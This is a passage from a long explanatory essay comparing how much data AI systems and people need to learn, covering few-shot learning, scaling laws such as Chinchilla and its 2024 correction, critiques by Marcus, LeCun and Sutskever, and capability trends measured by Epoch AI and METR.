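Nobody has published such a trial, and the evidence from long-running agents is indirect. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* had agents complete chains of up to ten steps in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, which supports the case for notes. Qwen3-8B could not complete chains longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts.

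| Steps in chain | Success of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Expected if each step succeeded 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 22% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 8% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

The researchers attribute the decline to the agent having more and more to keep track of. But success fell more slowly than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure, so the decline alone does not show that memory failed. The agent was also fine-tuned before it started work, so it was not learning on the job.

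Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, ran longer trials with stronger models. In its Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business and has tools for taking notes. In the first version, from early 2025, every model had runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. These failures did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, which suggests that memory was not the main cause. In the second version, the business starts with $500 and runs for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026.

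Neither model's weights changed during the year, so better models can manage longer jobs without continual learning. But a final balance doesn't show whether an agent ran the business better in December than in January. Andon Labs could test that by giving one agent its notes from the first eleven months and another only the current accounts, then comparing how well each managed the twelfth.

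## Learning from few examples, from 2015

A better memory helps only if the learner can learn from what it remembers, and people often learn a lot from very little. Someone who sees one electric scooter can recognise the next, guess how to ride it and sketch it. The leading image-recognition programs of 2015 typically trained on hundreds or thousands of pictures of each kind of object. This suggested that machines learn poorly and make up for it with far more experience. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and Chollet later built his definition of intelligence around it. If this explanation is right, machines should do well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are scarce.

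### Handwritten characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and programs on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Each trial showed one image of an unfamiliar character. The task was to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

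The researchers' program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as instructions for moving a pen. It finds several sequences of strokes that could have produced the example. It then checks how well the same strokes, slightly shifted or stretched, would reproduce each of the 20 candidates, and picks the best match.

Before the test, the researchers trained the programs on 964 other characters from 30 alphabets. They retrained some of the programs on just five alphabets, because most people know only one or a few. The table includes a later neural network, the prototypical network, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum gave the same test in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

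| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| People | 4.5% (own experience) | – |
| Siamese network (with extra altered images) | 8.0% | – |
| Simple image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

BPL could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once. Judges who compared its drawings with people's correctly identified the machine's 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

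A computer could already learn from one example in 2015, but only after people had built in knowledge of how handwriting works. When the researchers limited BPL to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14 per cent. The comparison with neural networks was not quite even, because BPL was also trained on recordings of people's pen movements, while the networks learned only from finished images.

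Neural networks later caught up by training on more background data. One reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent after its designers rotated the background characters to make four times as many and distorted the images. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) described deep learning as close to optimal at recognising a character from one example. But the prototypical network's error rate was 30 per cent after training on five alphabets, which suggests that such networks needed many different characters in place of many examples of each one. In 2019 Lake and colleagues also complained that no new program had attempted all five of their original tasks, which included inventing characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet.

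### Atari games

Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues extended the comparison to video games in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and reached human level on 29. It played each game for about 924 hours, while the professional gamer it was compared with practiced each for about two.

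DQN did especially badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, it scored less than a tenth as much as the gamer. An improved version eventually reached 83 per cent of the gamer's score, but after two hours it was hardly better than random play. Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the gamer's average of 4,335. This was an informal trial with only two players, but they learned far faster than DQN. A person who knows Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by a few points, while DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

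Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, cut the practice to two hours with a program called EfficientZero. It learns to predict how a game will respond to each action, then searches through the predicted futures, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. It also compares its prediction of the next moment with what happens, so it can learn even when the score does not change. Later it uses its improved model to re-examine old experiences and learn more from them.

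Researchers measure such programs by

score = (program − random play) / (person − random play),

so 100 per cent means human level. Across 26 games, EfficientZero's mean was 194.3 per cent and its median 109.0 per cent. DQN had needed 500 times as much play to reach 220 and 96 per cent. A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), reached 242.8 and 128.6 per cent with the same two hours.

The averages combine very different results from individual games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, EfficientZero scored 414 points to the person's 30.5, or 1,432 per cent by the formula. In Frostbite it scored 5 per cent, and V2 scored 25 per cent. V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games but scored zero in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that random moves almost never get the chicken all the way across, and the game gives no points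 for getting partway. A beginning program therefore has no success to learn from, while a person who sees a chicken and a road can probably guess what to do. The set of 26 also excludes games that require advanced exploration or memory.

On a little over half of these games, the gap in real playing time has disappeared, but the programs closed it by doing a great deal of computing between moves. In the discussion below a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that defends deep learning's record, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to ignoring this hidden practice when comparing machines with brains. A person who plays chess in their head is not paying attention to much else, so mental practice takes time that could have gone to new experience. If AlphaZero could learn from 100 real games and almost 40 million imaginary ones, Byrnes would still count the 40 million. That is reasonable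 for judging whether a program learns the way a person does, but less so for a robot that breaks something each time it fails, because only its real attempts cause damage.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Language gives a much larger ratio. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so the model had

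15 × 10^12 / (2 × 10^8 × 1.3) ≈ 58,000

times as much language. Patel puts the newest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and at the top of that range the ratio approaches a million.

However, a person who has heard or read 200 million words can't answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Japan in a dozen languages, as a large language model can. The ratio of a model's training text to a person's compares learners that know very different things, so it doesn't show how much text a model needs just to match a child.

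Entrants in BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12, or on 10 million in a harder category. The organisers' collection of text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books and film subtitles. In the grammar test, the model gets pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep", and passes each pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

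The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, passed about 86 per cent of the grammar items after training on 100 million words. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, GPT-BERT scored about 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50. As many words as a child encounters therefore seem nearly enough for learning to judge grammar but far from enough for learning common sense, at least with these methods.

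Scores in 2024 also rose with the amount of computation, partly because some entrants trained their models on the same text many times. For 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text, which is still more times than a child hears most conversations.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a common example because almost anyone can learn it. One learner in Florida needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, according to Transformer's article on alternatives to scaling. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles on real roads, about 133,000 times as far, and billions of miles in simulation.

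The ratio is misleading because Waymo's total mileage keeps growing after the system has learned to drive. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads when it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, and using that figure cuts the ratio to about 13,000. Many of the later miles came from carrying passengers, though some also helped Waymo improve the system and extend it to new cities.

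Self-driving cars also face a different safety standard from teenage drivers. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test and tolerates their unusually high risk of crashing for several years, but a company with thousands of cars has to show that serious accidents are rare. Even a system that learned to drive perfectly in one afternoon would need to drive a very long way to show this. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which is about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

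The teenager has also spent 16 years, or about 90,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long. Patel thinks people still need 1,000 to 10,000 times less experience than machines, even counting childhood. That estimate fits Tesla's figure of ten billion miles driven by customers with its software, or Waymo's simulated miles, better than Waymo's real ones.

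The LessWrong essay attributes part of the remaining gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same level. Byrnes accepts that it's unfair to ignore childhood, but points out that no known general-purpose program could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo did. The essay agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and a few ordinary improvements, could match a human driver, though nobody has tried this.

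### What people start with

Childhood learning also matters in games. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognise a ladder, a key or a monster by sight. When all the main clues about objects were hidden, people took over twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster in that game. Its full effect is probably larger, because players still knew that objects persist and that pressing a button tends to move something. A program that used artificial curiosity to explore hardly slowed down when the meaning of the objects was hidden, because it had never used that meaning.

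*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* anticipated this reply and agreed with it. The paper says that people never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success". On this view, DQN's main handicap was that it carried nothing over from one game to the next, and a better learning rule alone would not have made it play like a person. But the reply does not affect the comparison of words and tokens, because the 200 million words already include everything a person has heard since birth.

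Evolution might account for some of that gap. A model starts with random weights, while a baby inherits a brain that hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped. Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters hold two bits each, which is at most one bit for every 25,000 synapses. The genome could still hold a wiring plan, rules for learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity.

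Even a small inborn bias can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. Babies a few minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari test, including several in which earlier programs had failed because they almost never scored. But Agent57 needed far more play than a person does, so the extra reward for exploring was not enough to make it learn efficiently.

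Evolution is a poor explanation for skills that are too new for it to have shaped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point to Patel in November 2025. He thought evolution might have given people a great advantage in seeing and moving, but not in mathematics or programming, which people also learn quickly and reliably. He took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning. Evolution may therefore explain much of the gap between people and machines in learning to drive, but less of the gap in learning to program.

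People also receive far more than words. LeCun's estimate of what a child sees is one version of this argument, and Patel thinks that all the senses together might supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That would reduce Llama 3's advantage from a factor of 58,000 to between 150 and 1,500. The LessWrong essay uses a lower rate of information from the eye than LeCun did and estimates that a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes of visual data. That is nearly four times the storage size of a large text collection, so the gap disappears by that measure.

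But people born blind develop general intelligence without this visual data, and deaf people who communicate by signing and reading probably take in fewer than 200 million words. Sensory experience may still help with particular words and skills. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, but this may be only because nobody has yet found a good way to use the pictures. Byrnes adds that a fair count would also have to include the images that leading models train on.

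### Learning from examples in the context window

A trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its context window, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI drew wide attention to it in 2020 with GPT-3. In one demonstration, the prompt defined doing a "farduddle", an invented word, as jumping up and down very fast, and the model used the word sensibly in a new sentence.

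One simple form of in-context learning works by matching and copying. Suppose the context contains three unfamiliar symbols, each followed by a label, and then one of the symbols again. Attention compares the last symbol with the earlier ones, finds the closest match and copies the label that came after it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small model to do this with lists of random numbers. The researchers then froze its inner layers, attached new input and output layers, and trained only those on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model learned to label the characters from examples in its context, although its inner layers had been trained only on random numbers. Another network helped by first turning each image into a useful vector.

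In-context learning nearly closes the gap with humans on tasks that a page of text can explain, such as using an unfamiliar programming tool. The LessWrong essay argues that the right comparison is therefore between a trained model and an adult, since both have already done most of their learning. It cites the improvement on ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only a few examples each, as a sign that the amount of data models need to learn a new pattern is falling towards human levels.

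Patel replies that developers still need huge amounts of data to add skills to models already trained on most of the internet. Companies pay hundreds of specialists to produce worked examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. If a few examples in the model's context were enough, developers would have little reason to pay for this training. But some of the spending may go towards making a model reliable at work it can already do passably.

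### Whether larger models need less data

If larger models learn more from each example, sheer growth might close the gap. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error in guessing the next token:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The term with N is the error due to limited size, and the term with D is the error due to limited data. Patel asks how little data an infinitely large model would need to match an ordinary one. The term with N would vanish, so the term with D could grow by the same amount without making the total any worse. For a model whose developers had divided their computing budget between size and data in the best way, the data would shrink by a factor of

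(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5, and a corrected fit from 2024 gives about 7. Patel rounds this to ten. Developers often train smaller models on more data than is optimal under the formula, because small models are cheaper to run. These models would gain more from being larger. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the corrected fit gives a factor of about 33. Even that would only reduce the ratio from 58,000 to about 1,800.

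The calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the models researchers used to fit it. It also measures how well a model predicts text, not how fast it learns a skill. Still, the result is a serious problem for the view that the brain learns from less data mainly because it has more connections.

The LessWrong essay describes other ways to train a model with less data. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much new text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write documents related to the ones in its training collection, then added the new documents to the training data. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Both methods use extra computation to reduce the amount of data needed, but so far by much less than a factor of 1,800.

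A larger network can even learn worse from little data. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) started with a program that plays Atari games using a network of about 39 million weights. It scored 0.84 after two hours of play per game, where 1 is human level. Widening the network to about 210 million weights lowered the score to 0.72, probably because the larger network fitted its few experiences too closely. A group of five networks of the original size, which shared their estimates, had almost as many weights in total and scored 0.96. The group needed eight times as much computing time as the original, compared with 14 times for the single large network. The widened network used the smaller network's settings, so better tuning might have helped it.

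Sutskever thinks models have a more fundamental problem than the number of examples they need. In the same interview, he said that they generalize dramatically worse than people, and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first, with even more practice. This could explain why a model that wins programming contests may still make odd mistakes in an ordinary software project.

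Sutskever's claim is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. Another explanation for the same facts is that text was so plentiful for years that developers had little financial reason to make models learn from less of it. The LessWrong essay predicts that existing ideas, such as world models and replay of past experience, will close most of the gap once developers combine them and pay for the extra computation. Researchers could test this by teaching successive generations of models the same unfamiliar skill and counting how many examples each one needed. A steep fall in that number would support the essay's prediction, while no change would support Sutskever's claim.

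Patel himself doubts that poor sample efficiency will stop machines from doing much office work. A model has to read every public program on GitHub before writing one, which would make a human unemployable, but the model does this only once and can then be used billions of times. The disadvantage remains where data is scarce or the work keeps changing. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended jobs.

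## The debate over scaling, from 2019

A learner that needs thousands of times as many examples as a person can still match the person if somebody supplies them. One possible explanation, then, and a rival to all those so far, is that machines lacked only size, data and computing power, and that a fairly simple method would have produced general intelligence with enough of all three. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published book that rejects this view, describes its strong form as the claim that the statistical patterns of large and varied data already contain the structure of general intelligence, and that a big enough model will extract it.

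### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), before most of the evidence from language models existed. He concluded that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go and a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, in which some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical programs that did much more computation.

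Sutton thought researchers plan as if their computers will never improve. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Hand-written knowledge helps at once and then stops helping, while a method that can use the extra computation keeps improving. Sutton wrote that search and learning seem able to keep improving this way indefinitely. He advised researchers to build systems that can discover knowledge instead of writing the knowledge in by hand.

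"The Bitter Lesson" supports the scaling of language models less than its fame suggests. Sutton chose the cases, all of them successes in narrow fields, and he simplified at least one. Deep Blue searched on a massive scale, but its formula for scoring positions also relied on grandmasters' knowledge. The winning methods needed new ideas as well as better computers. IBM could not have built AlphaZero in 1997 just by using more chips, because nobody had yet worked out how to combine self-play, deep networks and tree search. Sutton also favours whichever method makes the best use of computation in the long run, but he does not identify it.

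### Power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) provided numerical evidence. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured how well they predicted text they had not seen. The error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. The loss, L, is the average error over many tokens.

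When the models had plenty of text, their loss followed a power law in the number of weights, N:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss followed similar curves as data and computation increased. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers. These results were the first strong quantitative support for the idea that scale matters more than design, although most of the comparisons were between variants of a single design. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curves to flatten eventually.

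*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from the same amount of text.

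Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that this advice was wrong. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Training programs make smaller changes to the weights as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, when the changes were still large. This made training on less text look less effective than it is and distorted the comparison between size and data.

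To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher. So by 2022 the slogan "bigger is better" was already false as a claim about network size alone.

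### A tenfold increase, worked out

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in the formula that Patel later used to estimate how much data an infinitely large model would need:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the next word after "She ordered a" could be "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

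Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants, which gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with ten times the computation can multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.2. The table starts from Chinchilla.

| Computation | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
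|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so successive increases help less. Chinchilla assigns the correct token a geometric average probability of 13.9 per cent. A hundred times the computation raises that to 15.2 per cent, and a perfect model would reach 16.2 per cent. An infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the last row.

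The correction is a reason to be cautious about relying on such formulas. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13 per cent. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 experiments. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) made a similar check with 115 points from a chart of loss against model size, and got a margin more than forty times wider than the published one.

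The corrected formula still recommends about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Chinchilla used, so the advice to developers did not change. But the estimate of E rose from 1.69 to 1.82. That shift is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, so E is not a precise measurement of how close models are to perfect prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any scaling law as a description of particular experiments, because other experiments can have different slopes.

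### From prediction to abilities

The formula predicts average loss, which may barely change when a model learns a particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model raises the probability it gives those answers from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, it has in effect learned to multiply. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, less than a hundredth of the gain from ten times the computation. Two models with the same average loss could therefore differ greatly in arithmetic.

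In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities as emergent, meaning that they were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from how answers were scored. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time scores 11 per cent, one at 95 per cent scores 60, and one at 99 per cent scores 90. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a leap in the score. This makes the leaps less mysterious, but knowing a model's loss is still not enough to work out its accuracy on digits or whether it can do a particular job.

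### The supply of text

If data must grow as fast as models, developers will run out of text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla ratio gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion weights and need

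6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP,

about 54 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the computation in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass that level around the start of 2028. Repeating the text four times, which works almost as well as new text, would support 16 times the computation and add less than two years.

Developers can also train on video, on text that models write, or on a model's own attempts at problems. A model can make unlimited attempts, but they help mainly where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. The objection is therefore sound, but it applies only to training by predicting human text.

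### The cost of each gain

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Their formula doesn't include a minimum loss like E, so the true figure may be even higher.

Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in spending. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, the computation used per run grows fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 40 per cent more computation each year. The cost then grows about 3.6-fold a year and reaches roughly $290 billion after five years. Few companies could pay that, so spending growth must slow unless the returns are enormous.

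Defenders of scaling point out that people buy models for what they can do, and that a small fall in loss may mean a program runs instead of crashing, as in the multiplication example. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount had halved about every eight months since 2012. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in computation, that has about the same effect as increasing computation 14-fold each year. But it also means that part of what people call scaling has been the invention of better methods.

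### Marcus on imitation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models approximate the statistics of their training data and fail when a problem differs too much from it. He made a similar point about neural networks in 1998. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, according to R&D World, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and gave examples such as image generators that draw five hands when the user asks for three. He also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, an observed trend that eventually ran out.

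An experiment by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in 2024 fits his account. They added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points in the worst-affected model and by 17.5 points in an early version of o1, a reasoning model. A child who understood the question would probably ignore the remark, so something was wrong with how the models handled it, but the weakness was already much smaller in o1.

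The usual reply is that predicting text well enough requires more than surface statistics. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective about to name the murderer at the end of a novel. To predict the name, a model has to work out who did it. Anthropic's experiment with spiders and ants supports this reply in a small way, because the model used an unstated intermediate concept to reach its answer. "Statistics" describes what training rewards, which a network can achieve by memorizing, by reasoning or by some mixture of the two. Marcus's argument is strongest about the mixture, because a high score on familiar problems doesn't show how much of it came from memory.

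### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun's objection concerns length. A language model writes one token at a time, and he argued in talks from about 2023 that each token carries some chance e of leaving the set of acceptable answers. If a wrong turn is permanent and every step carries the same independent risk, the chance that an answer of n steps is still correct is

P = (1 − e)^n.

If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent. LeCun concluded that a system that only predicts the next token cannot carry out long plans, however large it is.

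Now suppose a model can notice a mistake and go back. While it is on track, each step has a 1 per cent chance of taking it off. While it is off track, each step has a chance r of bringing it back. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at

r / (r + e).

If r is 20 per cent, that is 0.20/0.21, or about 95 per cent, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. It no longer declines exponentially with the number of steps, although the model makes mistakes just as often. A person who writes a long report also makes hundreds of errors and corrects most of them.

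The outcome then depends on r. It is high when a failed test or an error message exposes the mistake, and zero when the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file. Repairs can also introduce new mistakes. In the November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug, getting a second bug, asking again, and getting the first one back. LeCun's formula is correct under its assumptions, and reasoning models can do better than it predicts only to the extent that they violate those assumptions.

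He also argues more broadly that planning requires predicting the consequences of actions, which is why he works on world models. Language models do predict consequences in words, and agents now complete long software tasks, so the claim that token prediction *cannot* yield planning looks too strong. It is less clear whether token prediction yields good plans for a kitchen or a factory.

### Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons

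Single tests are a poor way to follow progress over years, because models reach the maximum score and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests on one scale. It assumes roughly that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and e is here the base of natural logarithms. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high C even if it never took the easy ones.

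Scores on the index did not plateau. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But the units are arbitrary, so the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra has no meaning outside the scale, and the index can include only abilities that somebody has made into a test.

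METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a task takes skilled people. It records how long they take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. These figures come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and its later measurements.

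| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In the January update, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

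Most jobs require an AI to succeed more than half the time. On METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute calculates that the 80 per cent horizon has also grown quickly, doubling about every 4.2 months.

The two horizons can also be used to test LeCun's formula. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32 per cent, of the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, so the model failed on many fairly short tasks, while according to METR's curve it would succeed on more of the very long ones than a constant risk would allow. Task length evidently explains only part of why it failed, and the kind of task must matter a good deal.

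METR warns that a 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. It also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and have results that a program can mark. In a METR study of 18 real software tasks in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the passing work that METR checked by hand was ready to use without changes. Horizons are far shorter in some other areas, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long. The last row of the table is therefore evidence that the model exceeded the range the test can measure reliably, and it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

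### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Both measures rose quickly while developers were changing what they scaled. Until 2024 they devoted nearly all their computation to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. With o1 they also began to devote a lot of it to reinforcement learning and inference. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people were posting online, some companies now used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He thought reinforcement learning could use so much because a model may take thousands of steps to produce one solution and then learn only a little from the grade.

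OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably the largest test of pre-training with little else added. It knew more and wrote better than its predecessor, but much smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, a reasoning model, used less training computation than GPT-4.5. In 2025, developers could evidently gain more from training models to reason than from additional pre-training.

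Pre-training was still useful. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that better pre-training makes every later step easier, because a more capable model needs to make fewer mistakes to learn from its own attempts, according to R&D World. A pre-trained model will sometimes succeed by itself, so it gets rewards to learn from, unlike the Atari programs that never scored in Freeway.

### Forecasts that missed

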